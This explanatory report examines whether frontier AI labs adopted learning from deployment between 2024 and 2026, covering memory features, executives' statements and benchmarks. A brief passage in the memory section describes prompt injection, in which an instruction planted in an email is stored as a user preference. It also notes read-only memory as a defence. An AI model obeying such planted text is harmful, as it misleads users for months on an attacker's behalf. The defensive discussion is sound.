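# Whether frontier AI labs adopted learning from deployment, 2024 to 2026

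## What it means for a deployed AI system to learn

Deployment-time learning is any lasting change in an AI system's behaviour caused by what happened while people were using it. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have mostly not learned in this sense. The developer trains a model, releases it and leaves it unchanged until a newer model replaces it. Between 2024 and 2026 the frontier labs (the developers of the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) added features that carry information from one use to the next, and some of their researchers predicted much more. Whether the labs have moved away from the older pattern depends on which part of a system changes and how long the change lasts.

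### How developers make and serve a model

A language model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in a large network influences the others. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network produces useful output. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalist's introduction to the subject, equates learning with this adjustment.

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text across a vast collection of documents. In post-training, the developer further adjusts the same weights using worked examples, people's ratings of answers, or rewards for solving problems that a program can check. The developer then saves a version of the weights (a checkpoint), tests it and deploys it. A user who praises an answer in a chat does not change the weights.

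The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) reduces this cycle to four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. It gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant that a company trains in January. The assistant has no information about a software library released in March, and it repeats a mistake on a team's code even after a hundred corrections, because the corrections don't change its weights. Eventually the company collects feedback, then trains, tests and releases a second version. The freeze helps outside testers because the model they examine is the same one that people later use.

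Anthropic states in its developer documentation that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, and that a newer version gets a new ID. What users tell a model therefore cannot change the weights behind that ID, and the model's knowledge lags behind the period in which it is used. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose ID carries the date 29 September 2025, had training data through July 2025 and reliable knowledge only through January 2025.

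Within a single conversation, a model adapts its answers to the text in its context window, which is the text it can process at one time, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the window holds the conversation, file contents, command output and any standing instructions, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. When the window fills up, the program summarizes the conversation, and detailed instructions from early on may be lost. A new session starts with a fresh window. The developer can reopen the old transcript, which stays on their disk, but a new session does not load it.

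### Places that can hold a lasting change

Suppose a coding agent, a model that runs commands and edits files in a loop, tries to build a program and fails. After forty minutes, it finds that the project compiles only with an older version of one library. A week later, the developer starts a new session and the build fails with the same error. Whether the agent has to work out the cause again depends on where, if anywhere, the finding was stored.

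The finding may be stored only in the context window. In that case, the developer can reopen last week's session and the agent can apply the finding at once, unless a summary has dropped it. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, rates the window as the fastest place to put information and the most volatile. The window has a hard limit on length, and how well a model uses a fact in a long text depends on where the fact appears.

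A more durable place is persistent memory, which is text about past sessions that a program keeps outside the model and adds to later prompts. It suits the failed build well, because Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* lists build commands and debugging insights among the notes that Claude Code writes for itself. The agent saves a line naming the library version. The program loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of notes at the start of every session, so the line is in the model's prompt next week before work begins. A longer repair is better stored in a skill file, a set of instructions or scripts that an agent loads when a task calls for it.

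The finding can still be lost or ignored. The agent does not save notes in every session, a line far down a long file does not load at the start, and Anthropic warns that the model treats such notes as context and may not follow them. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a general tradeoff in which an external record cannot damage what is in the weights, but the system has to retrieve the right entry and can introduce errors when it condenses old entries into new ones.

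An agent's harness, or scaffold, is the program that supplies the model's tools, fills its context window and runs the loop. A developer could change the harness to check the library version before every build, whatever the model proposes to do. *Continual learning for AI agents* (Chase, 2026) describes a way to automate such changes by running the agent over many tasks, storing the logs, and having a coding agent read them and suggest edits to the harness. The post appeared on the blog of LangChain, a company that sells software for collecting those logs, but Chase's division of an agent into layers does not depend on that product.

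The agent could also write a short script that finds and installs the right version and keep the script as a tool. The tool makes the same repair each time, which helps only if the repair was correct. Choosing the right tool also becomes harder when an agent has thousands of them.

Finally, a system can learn through changes to its weights. One build failure in a private project is poor training material for a model that serves millions of people, so a lab would more plausibly gather many such sessions and train a later model on them. That model might check library versions early in any project, even one absent from its training data, without needing a note. But it might just as easily fail to retain the specific fact about this project. Hou and colleagues find that weights are generally the hardest to change but give the most stable recall, while text outside them is easy for a person to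 inspect and easy to write, but less dependable in use.

### What counts as learning

The basic test of learning is whether a system undergoes persistent updates during deployment, which is close to a yes-or-no question. How well it learns is a matter of degree. A good learner updates constantly, gains useful knowledge and ability from little experience, and keeps the abilities it already had. A system that saves the note about the library meets the basic test, but learns only modestly well. It needed little experience to acquire the note and lost no existing abilities, but the note helps with only one fault in one project.

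If learning has to persist, some processes that look like learning do not count. A system can sample many answers to a question and choose the best, which may improve the answer, but the system itself is unchanged when it receives the next question. The boundary is less clear for in-context learning. If one session could run throughout a six-month project, its contents would last as long as anyone needed them, even if the developer erased everything at the end. Ordinary sessions are much shorter, and the model loses what it picked up in them when they close.

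Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues formalize the idea in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. After turn t of session s, a system has an internal state z(s,t), which can include earlier inputs and outputs, memories and weights. Its response to an input x comes from the probability distribution p(· | z(s,t), x). In a frozen system, z(s,t) equals z(0,0) for every t and s, so the distribution of answers to a given question never changes. In-context learning changes the state during a session, but the state resets when the session ends. Memory changes the state across sessions while the weights stay fixed. A system that trains on its own deployment also changes its weights.

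Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as continual learning, an older term for gaining knowledge and skills over time without losing earlier ones. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative applies the term only to changes in a model's weights and considers a chatbot's memory of past chats to be only lookup. Pacchiardi and colleagues also include stored text, but they exclude new model releases and fine-tuning that a user starts because, in their view, neither adapts continuously and automatically to experience.

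The definition of deployment-time learning above is broader than either version. It includes notes that an agent writes for itself, although whether these count as learning is disputed, and new models that a lab trains on records of how people used the previous one. Using a narrow definition would mean assuming from the start that the labs had changed little. However, the broad definition groups saved preferences with retrained models, and this report can distinguish them only by asking further questions.

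### Catastrophic forgetting

Unlike writing a note, updating a network's weights with new material can make the network abruptly lose what it learned before, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

McCloskey and Cohen showed in 1989 that a neural network can lose what it has learned when it is trained on something new. They trained a small network on 17 additions involving the number one, from 1 + 1 up to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 up to 1 + 9, until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it on 17 additions involving two. After a single pass through the new sums, the network could no longer answer the old ones properly. Even its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets, became much worse. McCloskey and Cohen tried changing the network's size and the speed of training, and in other runs froze some of the connections, but none of these changes solved the problem.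 They saw catastrophic losses only when the network was trained on old and new material in sequence rather than together.

This happens because a network of this kind stores each fact across many weights that it also uses for other facts. Training on the twos changes weights that the ones depended on, and nothing in the new material restores them.

Language models have the same weakness. Hou and colleagues cite tests on models with one to seven billion weights, in which domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as fine-tuning went on, and larger models declined more. They also cite later work that found part of the loss to be recoverable, because the model still had the knowledge but had stopped applying it properly to the task. The tested models are far smaller than the ones frontier labs sell, so the tests reveal little about how severe the problem is at the frontier.

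Developers can limit the damage by mixing old material with the new, as Transformer notes. This is easier in a large, planned training run than after each conversation. In the build example, a lab that trained its model only on library conflicts could end up with one that handles them well but writes worse code elsewhere.

### Four questions to ask of every system

When a deployed AI system learns, the change may be in its context window, memory, surrounding program, tools or weights. Companies often say in product announcements that a system "learns" without specifying which of these they mean.

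Updates differ in how soon they take effect. Chase distinguishes updates that an agent makes while it works from updates that a separate job makes afterwards by going through a batch of recent logs. The delay varies even more for updates to a model's weights. Training a new model on logged use can take months, while Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, has trained on live use and served new weights within hours.

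Forms of learning also differ in how many users benefit. In Claude Code, the agent's notes belong to one repository, a project instruction file is shared with the whole team along with the code, and an administrator can set instructions for an entire organisation. None of these helps users outside the organisation who have the same problem, but new weights usually do. A developer could in principle train a separate adapter (a small set of extra weights added to a fixed model) for each customer, but Chase observes that in practice most training is done for the agent as a whole.

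The hardest of the four questions to answer is whether the system can do something new or only has more information about its user. A note that someone prefers metric units makes the answers more convenient but doesn't make the system more capable. The note about the library saves forty minutes on a problem the agent had already solved once. Success on new tasks of a kind the system used to fail would be better evidence. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) is designed to measure something like this. It gives frontier models a series of tasks with a shared hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's strategy in a game, which a system can discover only if it retains information between tasks. The benchmark's gain metric separates what came from experience from what the model could already do.

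For the failed build, the answers come out as follows.

| Where the finding goes | How soon it helps | Who benefits | What the system gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Immediately, until the session ends | One developer | No repeat of the search |
| Memory | From the next session | One developer, or a team that shares the file | Familiarity with one project |
| Surrounding program | Once someone installs the change | Everyone who runs that version | A check that always runs |
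| Tools | Once the agent has saved the script | Everyone who has the script | A repeatable repair |
| Weights | Hours to months after training begins | Usually all users of the new model | Possibly a general skill with library conflicts |

### Five grades of evidence

This report uses five grades of evidence about adoption because a lab's stated interest in continual learning is very different evidence from a measured improvement in a product.

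1. A stated priority. Someone at a lab says that the problem matters or will soon give way. Transformer quotes a prediction by Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Such remarks are evidence of intention and confidence.
2. A research result. A method works in an experiment, often on a small model and on tasks that the researchers chose. Scores on *Continual Learning Bench* belong here even when the model under test is a commercial one, because the experience comes from the benchmark and not from customers.
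3. A product that changes text. Users can buy or download a system that keeps notes, instructions or skill files and reads them back later. Claude Code's automatic notes qualify.
4. A product that changes weights from live use. The company trains on what users do and returns the updated model to them as part of a repeating process.
5. A measured capability gain attributed to that use. Someone compares the system with and without the changes that came from deployment, holds the rest constant, and finds that it can do more.

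The grades rank evidence rather than techniques. A memory file could help its users more than a live training process that barely changes the weights, and it could reach the fifth grade if someone ran the comparison. Few comparisons between successive models would be enough, because labs usually change the pretraining data, the amount of computation and the post-training at the same time. If the new model fixes the build in two minutes, the reason could be any of those changes or training on the logs of last year's failed builds.

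## What the labs said about learning from experience

Between July 2025 and February 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all publicly discussed the fact that their models stop learning at release. They disagreed about how much this matters. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind listed continual learning among the abilities that a general intelligence would need and current models lack. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected to solve the problem, but thought most of AI's economic effect could arrive without continual learning. Some well-known researchers have founded companies to work on the problem.

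### The case for an era of experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) made the fullest argument that AI systems should learn from what they do. It predicted that experience would become the main source of improvement in AI, and that data from experience would eventually far exceed the human data used to train today's models. David Silver and Richard Sutton have both spent their careers on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour. The essay is a chapter of a forthcoming MIT Press book, and Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, reported on it in April 2025.

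Silver and Sutton accept that imitating people makes a model competent at many tasks. They doubt that imitation can take a model far beyond people, partly because developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the high-quality human data that could still improve a strong model. Human data also cannot contain a theorem that nobody has proved or a technology that nobody has invented. In their view, synthetic data helps only for a while, because any fixed method of generating it falls behind as the model improves. An agent that learns from its own actions keeps producing new data that matches its current ability.

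"Welcome to the Era of Experience" also includes a thought experiment about inherited mistakes. An agent that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one that learned from people 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by running experiments and revising their principles. A model that only imitates people of its own period can't correct its mistakes this way.

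The agents that Silver and Sutton want would have four features:

1. Long streams of experience. The agent keeps adapting for months or years, and not only within one exchange.
2. Actions and observations in the world. The agent runs code, operates a computer or reads sensors, as well as exchanging text with people.
3. Rewards from the world. The agent's score comes from measured consequences, such as a student's exam results, and not from an expert's opinion of its answer.
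4. Planning and reasoning about experience. The agent can develop ways of thinking that do not copy human ones, and can predict what an action will do before taking it.

The proposal about rewards is the most specific. Developers commonly ask an expert to judge an answer before anyone has seen its consequences, so an agent cannot discover a strategy that the expert doesn't appreciate. Silver and Sutton would let the user set a goal, such as getting fitter, and have a neural network turn it into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's reported satisfaction would then correct the choice of measurements. This depends on users noticing when the measurements no longer reflect what they wanted, which is easier with fitness than with medical or financial advice.

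Silver and Sutton's main evidence is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language. It started from about a hundred thousand human proofs, generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that a system can learn from experience what it could not learn from human examples alone. But the proof checker could determine with certainty whether a proof was valid, and no customers were involved. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier game-playing systems never progressed from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones. In 2025 they thought systems would soon do so, because agents had begun to operate computers and reinforcement learning had begun to work on open-ended reasoning.

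An era of experience could therefore arrive without any learning during deployment. A lab could train a model for months in simulated workplaces, then freeze its weights and release it. Most of the model's ability would come from experience, but none of that experience would be with users. Silver and Sutton also allow, in a footnote, that a system may adapt either by updating its weights or by using feedback in its context.

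### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek

Altman raised the subject himself in August 2025, at a press briefing for the launch of GPT-5. According to IEEE Spectrum, he called GPT-5 "clearly a model that is generally intelligent" but said it still lacked many important attributes. Windows Central quotes his main example, that GPT-5 was "not a model that continuously learns as it's deployed", and his remark that such learning "feels like AGI" to him. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can match people across all kinds of intellectual work. Semafor reported that at the same briefing Altman still described GPT-5 as a significant step towards AGI. He was explaining why OpenAI did not call the model AGI, which committed the company to very little.

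Hassabis has made the point more often. He named continual learning as a missing capability on Google DeepMind's own podcast in late 2025. A forum post about that episode, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, contrasts learning at every moment with learning every few months through a new training run. It also notes that he sometimes seems to use "long-term memory" to mean continual learning. The difference matters when judging what a lab has delivered, because a lab can provide long-term memory just by saving text.

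Hassabis's later remarks were clearer. At Davos in January 2026, he said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also doubted there that language models would lead to human-level intelligence. In New Delhi on 18 February, Hassabis put continual learning first among the things missing from current systems and defined it as "learning after they've been trained and put out into the world" (The Tribune, 2026). By this definition, better training before release would not close the gap. NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums* also lists continual learning first of three weaknesses in his speech, because most models are effectively frozen.

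The evidence about the Chinese lab DeepSeek is less reliable. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) describes a record of a May 2026 investor meeting in which the founder, Liang Wenfeng, appears to call continual learning a major unsolved problem and a step towards AGI. A Chinese newspaper obtained the record, and an institution involved in DeepSeek's investment told the newspaper that the contents were credible. DeepSeek has not confirmed them. The English version comes from automatic transcription, does not identify the speakers, and carries a warning that names and numbers may be wrong.

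### Amodei's case that most of it can wait

Amodei said on the Big Technology Podcast that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems", a remark that has circulated widely, usually without the rest of his answer. Transformer dates the remark to August 2025, but the transcript from The Singju Post (2025) says the episode premiered on 30 July. The host had read out a complaint by Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, that the lack of continual learning is a "huge, huge problem" because users are stuck with whatever abilities a model comes with.

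Amodei questioned whether being unable to learn from experience would hold AI back much. He asked the host to imagine a Nobel-winning biologist who could never read a new textbook, and said ten million such biologists would still make a lot of breakthroughs. He added that models do learn within the context window, and that nothing in principle prevents a window of 100 million words, which he estimated is roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. He suggested changing the weights through two nested training loops, one that learns within an episode and one across episodes.

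He said only at the end that there was "maybe some evidence" that the problem could be solved by scale and a slightly different way of thinking. Transformer's quotation omits the "maybe". He did not describe the evidence. He mostly drew a comparison with reasoning, which had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, until reinforcement learning worked on it. That one precedent is encouraging, but a program can check the answers in mathematical reasoning and cannot check much of what people learn at work.

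In *Dario Amodei*, an early 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei confirmed that Anthropic was working on having a single model learn on the job and saw "a good chance" of success within a year or two. He also thought that what models learn in training, together with what they pick up in context, might be enough for the very powerful AI he expects, and was certainly enough for trillions of dollars in revenue. He compared in-context learning to human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". He said that users rarely complain that a coding model lacks the familiarity of someone who has spent a year at the company.

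Patel replied that coding is a special case. A codebase already contains most of what a new engineer needs to learn, he said, while his video editors spend months learning his tastes and those of his audience. His own tools are perhaps seven out of ten at picking clips from a transcript, and he cannot coach them to improve over time as he could an employee. Amodei answered that a capable model could study the history of edits, read what viewers write online and question Patel's staff.

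Their disagreement is mainly about how much of a job exists in a form that a model can read. Amodei's approach should work well where the reasons for past decisions are recorded. It should work less well for knowledge that an editor gains by trying a cut and watching how people react, at least until the model has made many attempts of its own and kept the results, which requires the ability in question.

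The approach also requires models to work well with very long contexts. Patel pointed out that context windows grew from about 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023, then stayed in roughly the same range, and that users find models get worse as the window fills. Amodei called this an engineering problem. He said that a model trained on short contexts may do badly when used with long ones, and that the hardware has to store a lot of intermediate data for every conversation.

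People outside the labs have also argued that continual learning can wait. Transformer quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who calls it "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle that distracts clever people from more useful work. Lambert expects ordinary scaling to produce something indistinguishable from the way people learn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a weaker claim, that language models at about their present level would transform the world even if they never learned continually.

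Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, sets a much higher standard. He told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from arbitrary new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and absorb the result without overwriting what it knew. A long context window does much less than that. So Amodei, who says the problem may be easy, and Liu, who says it is really hard, may be talking about different achievements.

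### Sutskever and the new companies

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), rejects the idea of a finished model that can already do every job. In an interview with Patel on 25 November 2025, he argued that because pretraining improves a model at nearly everything at once, it had misled the field into thinking that general intelligence means having every skill from the start. He said that people instead have a base of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and learn what they need.

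Sutskever described his alternative as "a superintelligent 15-year-old", a keen student who knows little and would go on to learn programming or medicine. Such a system would go through a period of trial and error after its release. Patel suggested that copies of the model could learn different jobs and pool their knowledge, which would give one model every skill in the economy. Sutskever answered that broad deployment could bring very rapid growth, but he did not explain how the copies would merge what they had learned.

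The transcript's heading for this passage, "SSI's model will learn from deployment", is firmer than anything he said in it. He said "you could imagine" deployment including a learning period. He added later that today's methods would make some progress and then stall, and that nobody yet knows how to build the kind of system he was describing. The interview is therefore good evidence of what SSI is aiming for, but it gives little reason to think SSI had a method.

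Sutton has also founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They explained the plan on a Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. According to what they call the big world hypothesis, the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's picture of it will always be approximate, and the agent will have to keep revising that picture for whatever part of the world it is in. Sutton therefore considers artificial training data "a big mistake". Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echo, like a bat. Engineers would have to understand echolocation before they could generate useful data about it, but they might not have to if the drone learned from its own flights.

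One of the hosts, Sonya Huang, objected that several self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation and done well. Javed answered that large teams of engineers had built those simulators and fixed them whenever they didn't match reality, and he wanted the agent to do the fixing. His answer describes the cost fairly, but it doesn't show that a learning agent would be cheaper or safer on a public road.

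Oak Lab says it aims to build a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts. Its founders say catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind their continual backprop algorithm. Sutton mentioned during the recording that he had talked that day about investing with the hosts, who are from the venture capital firm Sequoia, so the claims are best read as a pitch.

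When Huang suggested that chatbots already learn through memories and context, Sutton replied, "Their weights never change." This test is stricter than the one in the footnote to his 2025 essay with Silver.

Silver also left Google DeepMind to found a company, and researchers have gone to two other start-ups, Core Automation and Thinking Machines, to work on continual learning. The Information reports that researchers at OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Amazon want to change how developers train language models, and mentions continual learning as one of the ideas being discussed. But the specific complaint it reports, from David Luan of Amazon, is about the order of training. Luan asks why a developer should teach a model poetry and horticulture if it will only handle customer refunds. A lab could follow his advice in full and still release a model that does not learn after deployment.

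### What the labs released afterwards

All of these statements are in the lowest of the five grades of evidence, and several only describe a gap, with no promise to fill it. The products the same companies were selling about a year later are better evidence.

OpenAI and Anthropic both focused on text. By late 2026 each had a background process, called dreaming, that rewrites the stored notes its models draw on. These products fit the part of Amodei's 2025 answer about context. They do not fulfil the part about updating weights, although the one or two years he gave in early 2026 had not passed by the end of that year. They also do not remove the limitation Altman described, unless consulting better notes counts as learning.

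Koray Kavukcuoglu succeeded Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, and by the end of November Google had released four new versions of Gemini. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu attributed the faster progress to AI systems that help develop later models. This differs from the mechanism Hassabis had called missing, because a model can help design its successor without learning anything from the people who use it.

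Silver and Sutton's prediction was more accurate, if experience includes practice before release. Amodei told Patel in early 2026 that reinforcement learning was improving models as steadily as pretraining had, across a wide variety of tasks. Patel asked why companies were spending so much on practice environments that teach models to use Slack or a web browser, if models could soon learn these skills on the job. Amodei replied that the aim was general ability, not a list of separate skills. That is a reasonable answer, but the spending still shows that labs expected the next gains to come from practice before release rather than from use by customers.

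The speakers' interests make their statements harder to interpret. A founder raising money for a continual-learning company has reason to call the problem decisive, while a lab head who sells fixed models has reason to say they can still achieve a lot. Cursor went further than any of the companies above by training on live use, which it started doing before SpaceX bought it.

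## Memory kept as text and read back into the prompt

Persistent memory is stored text that a program adds to later prompts. OpenAI has offered some form of it since April 2024, and its main competitors had added it by late 2025. The newest form is the dreaming features that OpenAI and Anthropic released in 2026. The versions differ mostly in whether the user chooses what to keep, the model chooses during a conversation, or a background process chooses afterwards.

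### From a conversation to the next prompt

Suppose someone tells a chatbot in March that they are training for a marathon, and in May that they have sprained an ankle. In June they ask for a weekend exercise plan in a new chat. Whether the plan suits them depends on five steps, any of which can fail.

The program first logs the conversations. ChatGPT can also draw on custom instructions, files in the user's library and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. More sources leave fewer gaps but also let in text that other people wrote. If an email contained the sentence "always recommend this clinic" and a later step stored it as the user's own preference, it could affect answers for months after the user had forgotten the email. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection, and memory makes it worse because the planted instruction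 outlasts the session.

A model then extracts what seems worth keeping. If it does this only after a cue such as "remember this", it misses details the user mentions in passing, such as a marathon. Extracting without cues catches more but requires more guesswork. For example, the model may record a question the user asked on behalf of a friend as a fact about the user.

The new notes have to be reconciled with the old ones. In a company FAQ quoted by the technology site Thurrott, OpenAI uses a note about marathon training and a note about an injured ankle as an example of memories that contradict each other and make personalization less accurate. A good merge would record that the user has paused training because of an injury, while a bad one might drop the injury or keep it for years after the ankle has healed. Some facts go out of date without being contradicted. A note that the user is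 flying to Singapore in July becomes false in August, even if the user never mentions Singapore again.

When the June request arrives, the program selects the relevant notes. OpenAI says ChatGPT searches the user's history for context only when this is likely to improve the answer. If the program selects too few notes, it may miss the one about the ankle and include a ten-mile run in the plan. Selecting too many may lead it to mention the ankle when the user asks for help with a tax form.

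Finally, the selected text enters the context window beside the question. The model has no other knowledge of the user, so it can't tell whether a note is wrong. The user may not notice the error either. ChatGPT can list sources below an answer, but the list may not include everything that shaped the response.

### ChatGPT from saved memories to Dreaming V3

OpenAI released its first version, saved memories, in April 2024. ChatGPT added entries to a list during the conversation, relying on strong cues to decide when to add one. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of the 2026 version, compares the result to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The entries also tended to become outdated, and users had to correct them by hand.

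In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT refer to past chats as well as the list of saved memories. It did this with the first version of dreaming, a background process that reads the chat history and writes up what it finds without being asked. OpenAI now calls this version Dreaming V0. It ran alongside saved memories for about a year, and OpenAI says it was never good enough to work alone.

Dreaming V3 followed on 4 June 2026, first for paying users in the United States. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes how the new system builds a prose profile, with sections on topics such as work, hobbies and travel, instead of the old list of separate facts. The system also updates the profile over time. For example, after a user's trip, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026", and ChatGPT goes back to recommending restaurants near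 the user's home.

Cost had limited who could have dreaming, because it is a background process that rereads conversations, and ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, some with several years of chats. OpenAI reports that it cut the computation needed to serve dreaming to free users by a factor of about five. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* notes that free accounts would therefore get dreaming for the first time.

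Users gave up some control in exchange. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out that the new summary page is harder to audit than a list of saved memories because it gives only a high-level view. Deleting a fact also takes more work now, because the user may need to remove it from the summary, the saved memories, the original chat, any files and any connected app. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the fact up but does not delete the source.

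Some users had relied on the old list because it was more precise than the profile. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user says they had treated saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer" and found the change very disruptive. Automatic rewriting is a drawback for that use. Users can switch back to the old list where the option is available.

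### OpenAI's evaluation

OpenAI compared the three versions, as offered to paying users, on three tests. The first uses prompts that ChatGPT can answer well only by recalling a fact about the user. In OpenAI's example, a user asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup", and a good answer depends on details from earlier chats about which camera, housing and flashes they own. The second checks whether answers follow the user's preferences, for example whether a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones. The third uses prompts whose correct answer has changed because time has passed.

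| Test | Saved memories (2024) | Saved memories with Dreaming V0 (2025) | Dreaming V3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying correct as time passes | 9.4% | 52.2% | 75.1% |

OpenAI's announcement presents the results as charts, so the figures here come from press and blog accounts. The Decoder reports seven of the nine figures. The 55.3% comes from Chaudhary's blog post *How OpenAI's Dreaming V3 Rewires ChatGPT's Memory from the Ground Up*, which agrees with The Decoder on the figures they share. The 9.4% is the least certain because its source, AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul*, also claims that OpenAI published no 2025 score for the time test, although both other accounts give one.

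The improvement is probably real, because the versions differ in ways that should matter on these tests. If the facts in the recall test came up only in passing, a system that saved facts only when prompted by the word "remember" had little chance of saving them. But the size of the gain is hard to interpret because OpenAI does not state how many prompts it used, who or what graded the answers, or whether the same model answered for all three versions. A stronger model in 2026 might have made better use of the same notes.

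OpenAI also writes that the model "is then rewarded" for using the context correctly. Developers use "rewarded" for both training and testing, and OpenAI does not say in the announcement whether it trained ChatGPT on similar prompts. If it did, part of the gain came from teaching the model to use memory before release, rather than from better notes.

Dreaming V3, which had the best scores, still failed about one recall prompt in six and one time-sensitive prompt in four. All three tests measure how well ChatGPT uses information about its user, but not whether it becomes able to do new kinds of tasks over time.

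### Claude's chat memory

Anthropic added chat memory later and in smaller steps. From August 2025, Claude could search past chats when a user asked. On 11 September, Anthropic added memory that works without a request, but only for Team and Enterprise customers, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic lets Claude remember previous interactions to streamline work* (2025) reported. Individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans got it around 24 October, according to Weights & Biases' *Anthropic unveils "Claude Memory"*.

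Each project has its own memory, a design that reflects the feature's first customers. VentureBeat gives the example of a product team that wants to keep its launch plans separate from its client work. This reduces irrelevant recall, since a note about one client can't turn up in a document for another, but it also means that a useful lesson from one project isn't available in others. Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams at work* also introduced incognito chats, which do not save to memory.

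In 2026 Anthropic replaced this memory with a new version and moved its users over. Users could export the old memory until 9 September, and Anthropic advised anyone who thought Claude had forgotten something to paste the missing part back in, which no company could offer as a fix for knowledge stored in a model's weights.

### Memory and dreaming for Claude agents

Claude Managed Agents is a service in which Anthropic runs agents for other companies, supplying the harness and the servers. Anthropic released memory for these agents as a public beta on 23 April 2026. The date comes from the AI Frontier Labs Release Notes Podcast's *Claude Platform on April 23, 2026* (2026).

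A memory store is a collection of text documents, and Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that the service attaches it to a session as a folder. The agent reads and writes the documents with the same tools it uses for any other file, and its instructions include a note on where to find them. The agent therefore does much of the selecting itself by choosing which files to open.

Anthropic also gave developers ways to repair a bad memory. The service keeps every earlier version of a document and logs which agent and session made each change. Developers can restore an old version, remove sensitive text from the history, or attach a store that the agent can read but not change. A read-only store is a sensible defence against planted instructions because an agent that comes across a malicious web page cannot write the page's commands into its memory, though the agent also can't save anything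 useful there.

Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* reports that the Japanese company Rakuten cut first-pass errors by 97% with agents that use memory to avoid repeating past mistakes. Notes can plausibly do that when the same few mistakes keep coming up. The result would be much weaker evidence about varied work, where errors rarely recur.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported that Dreaming for Managed Agents launched on 6 May as a research preview, and that developers had to request access. Dreaming is a scheduled job that reads past sessions and memory stores, looks for patterns and reorganizes the notes. It can compare the sessions of many agents and so find a mistake that each made only once, whereas the summaries an agent makes when its context window fills up cover one conversation. Developers choose whether the changes take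 effect automatically or wait for a person's approval.

The best-known figure about dreaming concerns Harvey, a company that sells AI for legal work. Its agents used dreaming to remember tool quirks and workarounds for particular file types, and Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that completion rates "went up ~6x in their tests". Anthropic does not give the number of tasks, the rates before and after, the model, or the definition of a completed task. It also does not say whether Harvey compared dreaming with ordinary memory or with no memory. If the comparison was with no memory, simple note-taking might account for most of the gain.

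A completion rate cannot exceed 100%, so a sixfold rise means that the agents had been completing at most about 17% of the tasks. The claim fits a rise from 3% to 18% as well as one from 16% to 96%, which would be very different achievements. With a starting rate that low, a few recurring obstacles may have been blocking most of the work, and one note about a file format the agents couldn't handle could then have let them complete many more tasks. That would be valuable to Harvey, but other customers should not expect a similar gain unless their agents fail in the same way.

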